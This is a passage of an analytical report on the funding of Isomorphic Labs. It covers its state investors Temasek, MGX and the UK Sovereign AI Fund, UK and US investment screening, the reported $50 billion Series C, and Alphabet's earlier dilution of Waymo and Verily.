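Temasek may have been comfortable investing partly because it already knew Isomorphic's owner, Alphabet. It names Alphabet among the digital companies it has invested in since the mid-2010s, and it had also put money into Verily, Alphabet's health-technology company.

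Temasek says it usually starts with a small investment in a young company and buys more if the company carries out its plans well. Its second investment in Isomorphic, in November, fits that policy. Temasek limits early-stage investments to 6% of its portfolio, and they made up about 4% in March. It is unclear whether it classes Isomorphic, which was raising billions of dollars, as early-stage. With no human trial to go by, Temasek must have judged any progress by laboratory results, new partners or the software. It may also have bought just enough to keep its percentage stake from falling.

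### Temasek and MGX compared

| | Temasek | MGX |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Singapore's finance minister owns all of it | Mubadala, a state fund, and G42, a private company, probably half each |
| Mandate | Long-term returns on its own assets, in almost any industry | AI and the infrastructure it needs, with money from Abu Dhabi and outside clients |
| Transparency | Yearly review with returns, debts and main holdings | Mainly deal announcements, fund totals and remarks by spokespeople |
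| Usual behaviour as a shareholder | Mostly minority stakes; seeks board seats or other rights where it thinks them appropriate | Joins or co-leads very large rounds, often buys again, takes a board seat if its stake is big enough |

On paper, Temasek is more state-owned than MGX. Its separation from the government depends on rules about who may appoint directors and draw on the reserves. MGX is probably half private, but its chairman is a serving national security adviser. Temasek's chairman held a comparable job in Singapore but left the government before becoming chairman. A foreign government worried about political influence would probably care more about this difference than about the percentage each state owns.

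Temasek's and MGX's mandates affect when they might want to sell. Temasek invests its own money, so it has no limited partners to repay and no fund with a closing date. It also defers part of its staff's pay for up to twelve years, which gives them a reason to care about long-term results. But it does sell some holdings sooner. In 2025 it sold, for S$8.2 billion, a 35% stake in an Indian business run by Schneider Electric that it had finished buying in 2020. MGX would face more pressure to sell if it bought its Isomorphic shares with its new fund.

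Temasek discloses more than the law requires, but little that helps explain its investment in Isomorphic. Singapore law lets it keep its accounts private because it has no more than twenty shareholders and none of them counts as a corporation. It has still published a review every year since 2004, and it includes audited group figures in its bond documents. The 2026 review gives percentage stakes in 30 major investments, most of them large listed companies or businesses that Temasek controls. OpenAI is one of the few exceptions, but the review lists that stake only as "<1" percent and withholds the company's value as confidential. The 2027 review might list an Isomorphic holding the same way or omit it.

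#### As shareholders

Temasek has taken control of only five companies outside its Singapore group in the past decade. It prefers minority positions, where it relies on voting and discussions with the board. It may propose one of its employees as a director where it thinks a seat is appropriate, but that director must put the company's interests ahead of Temasek's. As majority owner of Manipal, it helped plan acquisitions and strengthen the management. Manipal is a poor guide to what Temasek can do at Isomorphic, where it has a small stake beside a much larger owner, a position closer to the one it has at OpenAI.

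Temasek says that neither it nor its board has access to unpublished technical information or personal data held by the companies it invests in. This is reassuring for anyone who fears that a state investor could obtain IsoDDE, but it probably isn't literally true of every firm Temasek has set up. One of those firms, ClavystBio, has a director on Engine's board who would normally see unpublished research, since a drug company's board mostly discusses research until the company has products. ClavystBio is a separate firm, so the statement may still be accurate for Temasek itself.

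MGX also owns shares in the three model developers that Temasek holds, all of which compete with Google. Both investors belong to the AI Infrastructure Partnership, a group with BlackRock and Microsoft that invests in data centres and power. There is no public evidence that Temasek and MGX coordinate over Isomorphic, but they would probably judge its price against many of the same companies, so their decisions to invest are less independent than they look.

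Temasek and MGX are both "sovereign capital" only in the loose sense that a government stands behind some or all of their money. Readers can't tell from the term whether a serving official chairs the investor, whether outside clients share the profit, when the investor has to sell, or what foreign ties it has. G42 said it had sold its Chinese investments under American pressure, while Temasek's exposure to China grew by S$10 billion in the year to March 2026. A rule that treated all state investors alike would not account for Temasek's larger Chinese business interests or MGX's closer connection to a serving government.

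## The UK Sovereign AI Fund and the screening of foreign stakes

The third state investor in the Series B was the British government, through a venture fund that had opened less than a month earlier. Its stake is probably the smallest of the seven, but its authority to block or undo other investors' deals on national security grounds gives it far more power over Isomorphic than its shares do.

### A £500 million fund for start-ups

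The government launched the Sovereign AI Fund on 16 April 2026 at the London headquarters of Wayve, a self-driving car company. The fund has £500 million to invest. Its chair, James Wise, a partner at the London venture firm Balderton, described the team as "venture investors with a mandate" to back, on commercial terms, AI companies they consider national priorities. Tech.eu's *Sovereign AI moving at speed “Craig David would blush at”* (2026) gives its usual investment as £5 million to £10 million. Sovereign AI's website gives a range of £1 million to £10 million, although the site's description for search engines gives a maximum of £20 million.

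The fund aims to keep promising companies in Britain. Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, told Parliament in March that it would invest in strategically significant companies, "anchoring them here". According to Sovereign AI's *From investment to sovereignty* (2026), the concern is that British companies have too often had to raise capital abroad. The fund hopes that investing early, alongside private investors, will keep them in the country. Its priorities include medical research.

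Ministers set the fund's mission, budget and appetite for risk, but they don't normally choose its investments. According to *Sovereign AI Fund* (Narayan, 2026), an independent committee makes the vast majority of those decisions. The fund buys its shares through a state-owned company, British Technology Investments, whose board may decide exceptional cases. Nobody has said whether the Isomorphic investment was one of them.

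Isomorphic was an unusual choice for the fund. The Stack pointed out the mismatch in its headline, *UK government's "pre-seed to growth" fund invests in Google-owned AI lab*. Isomorphic was only the third company the fund had bought shares in, and it was raising about three times the fund's entire budget with Alphabet's wealth behind it.

The UK Government has not disclosed how much it paid. Its press release, *Government’s Sovereign AI invests in British-founded AI company*, gives the fund's typical range as £1 million to £10 million and adds that every company's circumstances are different. An investment of £10 million would have been about 0.6% of the Series B. It would have bought roughly 0.14% of Isomorphic at the hypothetical $10 billion valuation used earlier, or a third of that at $30 billion.

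### What it offers besides money

Sovereign AI (2026) promised Isomorphic access to Britain's largest AI supercomputers, visas, and other unspecified "levers" of the state. Its general offer to start-ups, detailed in *Procurement*, includes up to 1 million hours per company on AI chips in national machines such as Isambard and Dawn, equal to about 114 chips running continuously for a year. This would be very valuable to a small start-up, but Isomorphic already has access to Google's computers. The application round has closed, and there is no public sign that Isomorphic received any time.

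The fund also pays for ten fast-tracked visas for research staff, which the government grants within one working day. Isomorphic can easily afford visa fees, but the speed could help it hire a scientist who has other offers.

The health service may matter more in the long run. The fund advertises Britain's population-scale health data and clinical trial networks, and Isomorphic will soon need hospitals and patients for its trials. The fund did not specifically promise Isomorphic access to either the data or the networks.

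### No sign of a special right

The British government holds a "golden share", a single share with special powers, in each of Rolls-Royce and BAE Systems. These shares limit how much of either company any one foreign investor can own. There is no evidence that the government has anything similar in Isomorphic. Neither its release nor the fund's statement mentions a veto over a sale or a move abroad. The release says that every company the fund supports has a "meaningful presence" in Britain, but this doesn't oblige them to stay.

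Bristows' *State capital meets supercomputing*, written at the fund's launch, noted that other national funds often ask companies to keep their research at home, and that the British fund's terms were unclear. Darling's *Who owns the future?*, in the New Statesman, gave better evidence. It reported that freedom of information requests by Darling's organisation, The New Contract, had found that the government attached no conditions to the fund's investments. The article appeared around the summer of 2026, after the Isomorphic deal, so the finding probably covers Isomorphic too.

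The fund may still share in vetoes that belong to the preferred shareholders as a group, since it invests on market terms. But it holds 0.6% of the shares sold in the round, so its vote would matter only if the other investors' votes fell just short of the required threshold.

### Is the stake worth having?

Darling mainly criticises the fund for doing little for British sovereignty. More than a third of the companies it had backed were American-owned, and without conditions the state could not stop them from moving abroad or selling to a large technology company. Isomorphic already belongs mainly to Alphabet, so most of the profit will go to Alphabet's shareholders even if Isomorphic never leaves London.

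The government has answered this criticism for the fund as a whole. In a House of Lords debate reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Sovereign AI Fund* (2026), a peer asked how the government would stop growing companies from moving their headquarters out of Britain. The minister cited public computing, government contracts and other attractions, but no legal obligation to stay. Asked about dependence on American technology companies, she said that sovereignty meant having the "capability, access and influence" to make technology serve British interests, and that the fund was not meant to make the country self-sufficient.

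This is a reasonable defence of a fund for start-ups, for which £10 million and access to a supercomputer can change what they are able to do. It is weaker for Isomorphic, which was based in London long before the fund existed and could have raised the money without it. The stake does give taxpayers a small share of any success and officials a reason to stay in touch with the company. Demanding more would probably have failed, because Alphabet had no need to accept a veto for such a small investment.

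### Shareholder and regulator

The British state has other roles besides investor. Its medicines regulator must authorise any trials Isomorphic runs in Britain, its health service may buy the resulting drugs, and its ministers can intervene when someone buys into the company. A government that owns shares might be tempted to favour the company or protect its own investment. The financial incentive is tiny here, but ministers have publicly praised Isomorphic as a British success and would be reluctant to block its funding.

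Keeping the fund and investment screening in separate departments provides some protection. In May 2026 the fund belonged to the science and technology department, while the Cabinet Office handled screening. The government abolished the science department on 21 July and moved the screening team, the Investment Security Unit, to a new business department, according to Information Matters' *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #6* (2026). AI strategy went to the Cabinet Office, which in November published *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence* (2026), announcing a later investment by the fund. The fund therefore appears to have moved to the Cabinet Office, which would keep it separate from screening. However, science policy went to the business department, and if the company that holds the fund's shares went with it, the shareholder and the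 regulator are now in the same department.

### How Britain screens investments

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 applies to investors of every nationality, including British ones. Investors must notify the government before taking large stakes in sensitive industries, and the government can choose to review a much wider range of deals.

Whether the compulsory part of the regime applies depends first on what the company does. Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) lists 17 sensitive areas, of which artificial intelligence and synthetic biology are the closest to Isomorphic's work. Neither is an obvious fit. The 2021 regulations confine the AI category to advanced robotics, cyber security, and identifying or tracking objects, people or events. Drug design does not naturally fall under any of these. Mishcon de Reya's *National Security and Investment Act* (2026)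 explains that the government also decided in March 2026 to narrow the category.

The UK Government did not change the synthetic biology category when it refined its national security investment rules, according to its *Greater certainty for British businesses as national security investment rules refined* (2026). The category covers the engineering of biological parts that do not exist in nature. This might include a newly designed antibody, but the category's definitions and exceptions are detailed, so it is uncertain whether Isomorphic falls within it.

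If a company does fall into one of the areas, the size of the purchase comes next. A buyer must notify the government before it

- goes above 25% of the shares or votes
- goes above 50%
- reaches 75%
- gains enough votes to pass or block a class of shareholder resolution.

The buyer then has to wait for approval. A purchase completed without it is legally void, and the buyer risks a fine or prosecution.

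The discretionary part covers any industry and has no minimum stake. The government can "call in" a purchase for review if it reasonably suspects a risk to national security and the buyer gains material influence over the company's policy. Britain's competition authority uses the same concept. Under its guidance, it presumes influence above 25%, may look more closely at stakes of 15% or more, and can find influence at lower stakes in unusual cases. Board seats, special expertise and commercial agreements also count. The government normally has six months to call in a deal after learning of it, and no more than five years after the deal itself. Investors who want certainty sooner can notify the government voluntarily.

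The government has 30 working days after accepting a notification to clear the deal or call it in for a full review. That review takes another 30 working days, which the government can extend by 45. It considers how sensitive the company is, who the buyer is, and how much control the buyer gains. It can then approve the deal, impose conditions, or block or unwind it.

### MGX and Temasek under the British rules

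Neither MGX nor Temasek is likely to have come near 25%. Even an investor that bought the entire Series B would have received more than 25% of Isomorphic only if the post-money valuation was below $8.4 billion. Alphabet's accounts suggest that all four outside investors together bought far less. Compulsory notification would therefore not have applied to either investor, whichever area Isomorphic's work falls into.

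The British government could in principle review a stake for material influence. The closest precedent involves e&, a telecoms group controlled by the Emirati state, which built up a stake of about 14.6% in Vodafone and signed a strategic agreement that gave it a seat on Vodafone's board. In January 2024 the government found that the stake and the agreement together posed a national security risk, and allowed them only on conditions that included a committee at Vodafone to oversee sensitive work.

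Vodafone runs telephone networks and supplies the government, so it is much more sensitive than a drug designer, and e& had a far larger stake in it than MGX probably has in Isomorphic. The case still shows that an agreement signed alongside the shares can matter as much as the number of shares. A few percent of Isomorphic would not normally give MGX or Temasek material influence, but it might if combined with a board seat and a contract to share technology or health data.

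The compulsory rules could have affected Alphabet more than either state investor. Dechert notes that the rules also cover reorganisations within a group, even when the ultimate owner stays the same. Alphabet would therefore have needed approval to place a new holding company above Isomorphic Labs Limited after the Act took effect in January 2022, if Isomorphic's work falls into a listed area.

The Act also gives the government some powers that its shares do not. It could block a foreign takeover of Isomorphic, or call in a transfer of patents or code to another company, but only on national security grounds, not to protect jobs or tax revenue. It could not use the Act to stop Isomorphic from moving its managers and laboratories abroad.

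### The American committee

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, or CFIUS, is a group of government departments led by the Treasury. It can review deals in which a foreign investor gains control of an American business, and some smaller investments. Isomorphic's site in Cambridge, Massachusetts, could bring its American operations under the committee's jurisdiction. The case for jurisdiction would be stronger if investors bought shares in an American holding company.

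A stake of 10% or less is generally exempt from the rules on control if the investor holds it only as a passive investment. A small stake can still come under the rules for non-controlling investments, but only if two conditions are met.

The American business must be sensitive, for example because it develops technology subject to certain export controls, or keeps identifiable genetic test results or health data on more than a million people. Isomorphic has no trial patients yet, and ordinary drug-design software is probably not subject to these controls, though that could change quickly. In June 2026, for example, the United States briefly placed export controls on Anthropic's most capable models.

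Besides shares, the investor must also receive a board seat, an observer's seat, access to unpublished technical information, or a say in decisions about the sensitive technology or data. The observer's seat that state investors sometimes obtain in a side letter would therefore count in the United States, even though it carries no vote.

Filing is usually voluntary. It is compulsory for some investments in export-controlled technology, and when an investor that is at least 49% state-owned buys 25% or more of a sensitive business. Temasek is at least 49% state-owned, and MGX probably is too if Mubadala owns half of it, but neither is likely to hold 25% of Isomorphic.

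### Whether anyone reviewed the round

There is no public sign that Britain or the United States reviewed the Series B. The British government's release and the fund's statement do not mention a review. This is weak evidence that none took place, because Britain publishes its final orders, which block deals or impose conditions, but not its decisions to call deals in for review. Information Matters noted on 24 July that the latest final order dated from 1 July, without naming the company involved. CFIUS keeps its cases confidential, and they usually become public only when the president orders a deal blocked. Either government could have examined MGX's or Temasek's stake and cleared it without announcing it.

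## The Series C of November 2026: new leads and a reported $50 billion valuation

On 8 October 2026, less than five months after the Series B, Bloomberg reported that Isomorphic was in early talks to sell more shares at a valuation between $40 billion and $50 billion. Bloomberg's sources gave neither the size of the round nor the names of any buyers, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Alphabet spinoff Isomorphic Labs reportedly raising funding at up to $50B valuation*. Other reports, including *Alphabet's biolab in funding talks at $40B valuation* (Gonzalez, 2026), relayed Bloomberg's story and don't independently confirm it.

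In its second report, on 4 November, Bloomberg put the round at about $5 billion and the valuation at about $50 billion. Its unnamed sources warned that the deal had not closed and the details could change, according to Dina's *Isomorphic Labs valuation could hit $50bn in a $5bn funding round* (2026). On 17 November the company announced that it had raised $5 billion. It published no valuation and declined to give Reuters one, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026).

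The $50 billion valuation comes from anonymous sources who spoke to one news organisation before the deal closed. They were right about the $5 billion raised, which makes their valuation more believable. It is unclear whether that valuation included the new cash. If it didn't, the post-money valuation was about $55 billion, which might be why *诺奖得主，融了330亿* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, puts it above $50 billion. The calculations below assume a post-money valuation of $50 billion.

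### The new investors

Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital led the round. Greenoaks is a San Francisco firm that makes a small number of large technology investments. Sequoia is one of Silicon Valley's oldest venture firms and was an early investor in Google. Andreessen Horowitz, another big Californian venture firm, also invested, as did "several other new investors" whom Isomorphic Labs did not name. The company called the round oversubscribed, meaning investors offered more money than it accepted, but did not say how much more.

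Neil Mehta, the founder of Greenoaks, called drug discovery "an optimization challenge of almost infinite scale". He praised Isomorphic's team and said the company was building systems that predict complex biological behaviour with remarkable accuracy. Konstantine Buhler, a partner at Sequoia, said the company was building "foundational technology for the future of medicine" and turning AI into "a growing portfolio of drug candidates".

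Buhler's and Mehta's statements, like Kushner's for Thrive, were written for a press release. Buhler mentioned drug candidates, whereas Kushner had spoken only of the team and the engine, but neither Buhler nor Mehta named a drug, a result or a price. Both described Isomorphic more as a technology company than as a drug company, which fits what their firms usually invest in.

All seven Series B investors bought shares again. Isomorphic Labs described Alphabet's contribution as "continued significant investment" and listed the other six only as participants. The wording suggests that Alphabet invested a large amount, though "significant" could mean $500 million or $3 billion. Eluri (2026), in the biotech newsletter *Milestone Monday*, wrongly describes the $7.7 billion from all three rounds as money from outside investors. Alphabet and its two funds supplied part of it, and possibly most of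 the Series B.

### What the new leads say about the price

Thrive already owned Isomorphic shares when it negotiated the Series B, so a gain on those shares would have offset part of any overpayment. Greenoaks and Sequoia had no known earlier stake, so they would bear the full cost of overpaying and had a stronger reason to bargain.

Newcomers led the Series C, whereas Thrive had led both earlier rounds. 虎嗅网's *AI制药史上最大融资来了* (2026) describes this change as a shift in pricing power from the parent company and sovereign funds to leading venture firms, which overstates it because Thrive is also a venture firm.

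Their agreement is still an imperfect test. Bloomberg's sources gave a price range early in the talks, so Isomorphic may have proposed the price itself, and the reported result was at the top of that range. In an oversubscribed round, an investor that bargains too hard can lose its place. The winner is often the investor with the most optimistic estimate, a problem economists call the winner's curse.

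The November price also doesn't show whether the May price was fair, because the May valuation is still secret. If it was $10 billion, the Series B shares rose to 4.5 times their purchase price in six months, and Thrive and the other Series B investors bought very cheaply. If it was $30 billion, the shares rose by half.

### Why Thrive joined without leading

Neither Thrive nor Isomorphic has explained why Thrive did not lead a third time. The simplest possible explanation is the size of the round. A lead investor buying a third of it would have needed about $1.7 billion, nearly three times the average amount Thrive's newest fund can put into each of its main holdings.

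Isomorphic and its shareholders may also have wanted a new investor to set the price. Thrive had led the previous two rounds, so a $50 billion valuation from it would have persuaded fewer people, and a credible price matters if the company ever lists its shares or separates from Alphabet. Thrive may also have thought the price was too high to lead the round. It did buy some shares, but investors often do that just to keep their percentage from falling, so its participation supports the price less than leading would have.

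Hassabis said he chose Thrive in May because he didn't want to spend months meeting investors, but the speed of this deal also casts some doubt on that explanation. If the talks really were at an early stage on 8 October, Isomorphic found two new leads and closed a much larger round in under six weeks. Raising money may have been easier in November because the company had just completed a round and had its documents ready.

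### What investors knew about the drugs

By November Isomorphic Labs had more than 20 programmes under way. It reported "positive preclinical results" in its own cancer and immunology programmes and in work with partners. MoveTheNeedle.news pointed out that the company did not publish the data, identify the first drug candidate or say when a patient might receive it.

"Preclinical" evidence can mean that a molecule blocked its target in a dish, shrank tumours in mice, or passed the animal safety studies that regulators require before a human trial. The last of these is far more valuable to an investor. Greenoaks and Sequoia presumably saw the data in confidence and could tell which kind of evidence it was.

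"Our hypothesis has been proven," Jaderberg said, according to Dina, adding that the preclinical data was helping the company prepare for clinical work. If the hypothesis is that AI can design promising molecules quickly, the unpublished data may well support it. But preclinical data cannot prove that those molecules will be safe and effective in people, and most drugs that look good in animals fail in trials.

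The trial timetable became less definite as the company's valuation rose. In January 2026, after the disputed end-2025 target had passed, Hassabis said he expected trials by the end of the year. On 2 November, Jaderberg told a conference in London that the work was still preclinical and that the company was in its "first innings". When the round closed two weeks later, Hassabis would not renew the target, saying only that regulatory submissions were on track and that there would be more news in 2027.

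A company must submit its laboratory and animal data to a regulator before it can test a drug on people. In the United States, it may begin the trial if the regulator raises no objection within 30 days. Isomorphic could therefore still begin a trial in December 2026 if it has already filed, but Hassabis would probably have kept the target if he expected that, so a start in 2027 looks more likely.

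Hassabis's ambitions have grown. In January, Fortune (2026) reported a goal of dozens of drugs a year. In November he told Bloomberg he was building a platform "to do hundreds of drugs a year", according to Dina, and wanted to move beyond small molecules into "pretty much all modalities", meaning every main type of drug. The American regulator approves only about 50 new drugs a year from the whole industry, so he probably meant drug designs. No regulator has yet approved a drug designed by AI.

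### Is $50 billion too much?

A rough calculation shows how much investors are betting on drugs that Isomorphic hasn't started work on yet. Excluding the $5 billion in new cash, investors value the business at about $45 billion. Suppose 20 programmes reach human trials and the whole $45 billion has to come from the ones that win approval.

| Share of programmes approved | Approved drugs | Value needed per drug |
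|---|---|---|
| 12%, the historical rate | 2.4 | $18.8 billion |
| 24% | 4.8 | $9.4 billion |
| 50% | 10 | $4.5 billion |

At the historical success rate, each approved drug would have to be among the industry's biggest sellers. The calculation also favours Isomorphic because it ignores trial costs and the years of waiting, and assumes Isomorphic keeps all the value of drugs it shares with partners. The current programmes could justify the price only if they succeeded several times as often as usual. Otherwise, investors are paying mostly for drugs the engine may design later.

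The company's supporters see it roughly that way. GEN, a biotechnology magazine, describes billion-dollar investments going to platforms built on models and computing power, with much less going to single drugs. Jaderberg said on Sequoia's podcast that the work "isn't about developing therapeutics for a particular indication or target". On this view, the platform will produce more programmes after the first 20.

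The supporters' best evidence is that drug companies keep signing deals with Isomorphic. Merck announced its cancer collaboration on 19 November, two days after the round. According to Morningstar, the deal covers only one target, but Merck will supply data for the engine as well as money. Such deals take months to negotiate, so the new investors may well have known about it before they invested. Isomorphic has also gained some members of the original AlphaFold team, which DeepMind broke up in July, according to 虎嗅网.

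Comparisons with competitors support the sceptics. Recursion, an American company that also uses AI to find drugs, already has drugs in human trials, but its stock market value was about $1.9 billion in November. Huxiu (虎嗅网) calculates that Isomorphic's reported valuation is more than 25 times that. Investors valued Chai Discovery, whose business is closer to Isomorphic's, at $3.8 billion in its July funding round.

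Insilico Medicine is further ahead in clinical trials. Its AI-designed drug for lung scarring, rentosertib, showed signs of improving lung function in a 12-week trial with 71 patients. *50亿美元！AI制药最大单笔融资诞生* (王, 2026) reports that the drug entered a Phase 3 trial in September, the last stage before a company normally seeks approval. The trial will follow 320 patients in China for a year. Eli Lilly has also agreed to pay Insilico $115 million upfront, more than the $82.5 million that Isomorphic received from Lilly and Novartis combined. Isomorphic's high valuation therefore doesn't rest on larger upfront payments from drug companies. The contracts may cover different amounts of work, so we can't use the payments to judge whose technology is better.

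The 25-fold gap with Recursion comes partly, but not entirely, from the way people calculate private valuations. The $50 billion is the price of one new share multiplied by the total number of shares, but the new shares probably carry a right to be repaid first. If a buyer paid only $10 billion for Isomorphic, the Series C investors could recover their full $5 billion under the usual terms, while a Recursion shareholder would lose money in a similarly low sale. The leads may therefore have agreed to the $50 billion valuation without believing that every share was worth the price they paid.

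Supporters can reply that Recursion is cheap because its own drugs disappointed, and that Isomorphic has better models. Sceptics see those disappointments as a warning, because investors once had high hopes for Recursion's platform too, and for that of Exscientia, a British pioneer of AI drug design. Drugs from both companies failed in people. Exscientia dropped a cancer drug during early trials in 2023, and Recursion, which bought Exscientia the following year, has since abandoned several drugs of its own. IsoDDE's benchmark results are better than anything those companies had when they began, but they measure how well it predicts molecules, not how well drugs work in people.

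Faster design may also save less time than investors hope. An industry practitioner quoted by 刘 (2026), in *当AI开始“造药”*, warned that huge sums cannot guarantee a market-ready drug, and the article adds that better predictions won't shorten clinical development to the same degree. The head of research at Novartis, one of Isomorphic's partners, similarly told Fortune that nobody can bypass human safety trials. AI could still save years overall if it raised the success rate, because fewer trials would be wasted, but there is no clinical evidence that it raises that rate.

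Dogum, in *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026*, is optimistic about AI's usefulness but highly doubtful that it will cure most diseases within ten years. Competition is also increasing. OpenAI and Anthropic have entered the field, and Boltz, whose open-source model competes with IsoDDE, has raised $110 million. That is far less than $5 billion, but a free or cheap model nearly as good as IsoDDE would make it harder for Isomorphic to charge high prices for its designs.

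Other biotech investors say the days of funding anything with an AI label are over, according to Eluri. Isomorphic has escaped this caution, probably because much of its money comes from technology investors. Ben Zercher of PitchBook told BioSpace in May that such rounds "give tech capital a place to go in biotech" and that the split between technology and biotech investors was probably healthy. The split also means that most of the investors setting Isomorphic's price do not specialise in valuing drugs.

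The round closed during a sell-off in technology stocks. In *AI drugmaker Isomorphic restocks with $5B fundraise*, Jensen (2026) linked the sell-off to the downfall of Nvidia's chief executive and to voters' anger about data centres, and wrote that Isomorphic's investors "appear unfazed". The investors did complete the deal, but they may have agreed on the price in a calmer market, because Bloomberg had reported the $50 billion valuation before Nvidia's chief executive left the post.

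It will take time for clinical results to show whether that price was justified. The first trial of a drug mainly measures safety and dose. Isomorphic's first regulatory filings are for a cancer drug, and early cancer trials usually enrol patients instead of healthy volunteers, so some signs of whether the drug works could appear within a year or two of the first dose. Reliable evidence that the engine improves success rates would require results from many drugs, which probably won't be available until well into the 2030s. Isomorphic will probably sell more shares or go public long before then.

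## Waymo and Verily: what outside money did to Alphabet's control before

If Isomorphic keeps selling shares, Alphabet will have to decide how much of the company to keep, as it already has with two older companies, Waymo and Verily. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has raised more than $27 billion by selling shares since 2020, and Alphabet still owns most of it. Verily, a health-technology company, first took outside money in 2017, and Alphabet gave up control of it in March 2026.

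### Waymo's four rounds

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and became a company under Alphabet in 2016, according to Octus, a news service for lenders. It first took outside money in 2020. The table lists the four rounds since then, based on Waymo (2020), Waymo's *Transforming mobility with the confidence of world-class investors* (2021) and *Accelerating our global growth* (2026), and, for the 2024 round, Fortune (2024) and OODA Loop's *Alphabet’s self-driving unit Waymo closes $5.6 billion funding round*.

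| Announced | Amount | Lead | Valuation | State-backed investors named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | $2.25 billion, later raised to $3.2 billion | Silver Lake, Canada Pension Plan Investment Board, Mubadala | Not published | Mubadala, Canada Pension Plan Investment Board |
| June 2021 | $2.5 billion | None named | Not published | Mubadala, Temasek, Canada Pension Plan Investment Board |
| October 2024 | $5.6 billion | Alphabet | Not published; about $45 billion in later press reports | None |
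| February 2026 | $16 billion | Dragoneer, DST Global, Sequoia Capital | $126 billion post-money | Mubadala Capital, Temasek |

Mubadala, the Abu Dhabi fund that helped found MGX, bought shares in three of the four rounds. In 2026 it did so through Mubadala Capital, an arm that also manages money for outside clients. The Canada Pension Plan Investment Board, which invests Canadians' public pension contributions, is also a public body, though it works at arm's length from the government. The list of investors in the 2024 announcement ended with "and others", so a state investor could have taken part without being named.

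### How Alphabet kept its majority

Waymo called Alphabet its "majority investor" in February 2026, and Octus also describes Alphabet as the majority owner. The exact percentage is not public.

Alphabet protected its stake in Waymo's latest round by buying most of the new shares. According to Bloomberg's *Waymo Raises $16 Billion From Alphabet and Others to Expand* (2026), Alphabet planned to supply $13 billion of the $16 billion. Waymo confirmed that Alphabet took part, but not how much it paid. Alphabet's accounts support the report, because they show that it received $3.2 billion that quarter from outside investors in its subsidiaries. Together, the $13 billion and $3.2 billion slightly exceed the size of the round, possibly because of rounding or a small share sale by another subsidiary.

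Three outside firms led the Waymo round, but Alphabet probably paid for about four-fifths of the shares, which makes a similar split at Isomorphic more believable. The estimate that outsiders had supplied only about 27% of the Series B by the end of June relies on the same line in Alphabet's accounts, which closely matched a separate press report in Waymo's case. Some of Isomorphic's investors may still have paid later.

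The high price also limited the dilution. Waymo sold $16 billion of shares at a post-money valuation of $126 billion, so the new shares made up 12.7% of the company. If Alphabet had owned 75% beforehand and bought nothing, its stake would have dropped to about 65%. Buying $13 billion of the shares would have raised it to about 76%. With that purchase, Alphabet's percentage would have fallen only if it had owned more than 81% before the round.

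The state investors' purchases were small by comparison. Fourteen named investors from outside Alphabet put in roughly $3 billion together. That is a little over $200 million each on average, enough to buy less than 0.2% of Waymo. Mubadala and Temasek also own shares from earlier rounds, but there is no sign that either has a large stake.

### What Waymo's outside investors gained

Some of the outside investors got board seats at the start. Waymo set up an "operating board", its first outside oversight, with the 2020 round, according to a Bloomberg story in Claims Journal, *Alphabet’s Waymo Raises $2.25 Billion For Driverless Cars* (2020). Egon Durban of Silver Lake and Ryan Selwood of the Canada Pension Plan Investment Board were to join it. The story mentions no seat for Mubadala, although it co-led the round with their firms.

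It is unclear who sits on Waymo's board now or what it can decide. When John Krafcik stepped down as chief executive in April 2021, he told staff in a farewell email that his successors had the confidence of "Waymo's board and Alphabet leadership" (Waymo, 2021). This suggests that both had some say in the appointment, but the email is weak evidence of who made the decision.

The investors have had less success getting their money out. Krafcik said in 2020 that full independence for Waymo was "certainly a possibility" one day. More than six years later, Waymo is still part of Alphabet and has not listed its shares. The investors do have large paper gains. If the reported $45 billion valuation for 2024 is right, the shares were worth about 2.4 times as much by February 2026.

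In December 2026, Waymo was in early talks about a sale of roughly $500 million of employees' shares at a valuation of about $140 billion, according to 中财网's *Waymo估值升至1400亿美元 自动驾驶龙头获资本青睐* (2026). Blackstone and Sequoia were negotiating to lead the purchase. Fóri (2026), in *Alphabet*, describes it as a sale *to* employees, but that is hard to reconcile with two investment firms leading it. A deal like this pays employees and gives the company a new share price, but outside investors get cash only if Waymo lets them sell too.

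Some investors in Alphabet's subsidiaries may have another way to exit their investment. In its report for the first quarter of 2026, Alphabet classed $1.8 billion of outsiders' stakes as "redeemable", up from $841 million three months earlier. Under American accounting rules, a stake is redeemable if the company might have to buy it back on a set date, at the holder's request, or after an event the company doesn't fully control. Alphabet does not say which subsidiaries these stakes are in. Waymo is an obvious candidate because its $16 billion round came in the same quarter as the increase, but this is an inference.

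There is little evidence that state investors shaped Waymo's strategy. On the day Mubadala's investment became public in 2020, Krafcik named the Middle East as a possible place to expand. Waymo has since chosen Tokyo, London, Munich and Singapore. Temasek is based in Singapore, but the launch planned there for 2028 makes commercial sense even without Temasek, and there is no public sign that Temasek asked for it.

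#### Borrowing instead of selling shares

In October 2026 Waymo borrowed $5 billion, its first debt. *‘Complement our equity financing with debt’* (Dina, 2026) reports that Pimco, Blackstone and Sixth Street led the loan and that ten other lenders joined. Loans don't dilute shareholders, so this one didn't reduce Alphabet's stake. But lenders to a loss-making company usually ask for limits on further borrowing, dividends and asset sales, which can restrict management as much as a shareholder's veto. The terms of Waymo's loan are mostly private.

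The interest rate on Waymo's loan was 5.25 percentage points above a benchmark, according to Bloomberg's sources. Alphabet's floating-rate notes due in 2028 pay 0.52 points above what is probably the same benchmark. On $5 billion, the difference comes to nearly $240 million a year. Alphabet could have borrowed the money far more cheaply and passed it on to Waymo. Its decision not to suggests that Waymo's lenders bear the risk of the loan, rather than Alphabet. The loan also gives Waymo its own borrowing record, which would be useful if it ever left the group.

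### Verily: from Temasek's money to a minority stake

Verily came out of X, Google's laboratory for ambitious long-term projects, about ten years ago. Temasek bought a minority stake for $800 million in January 2017. Claims Journal notes that Silver Lake and other investors followed in early 2019. Their round raised $1 billion, and Alphabet led another $1 billion round in 2022.

Alphabet kept control throughout those years, while Verily became a narrower and more separate business. Verily stopped relying on Google's computer systems in late 2024 and closed its medical-device division in 2025 to focus on software and health data. Its chief executive, Stephen Gillett, called this period "sometimes difficult" in Verily's *Our Next Chapter* (2026).

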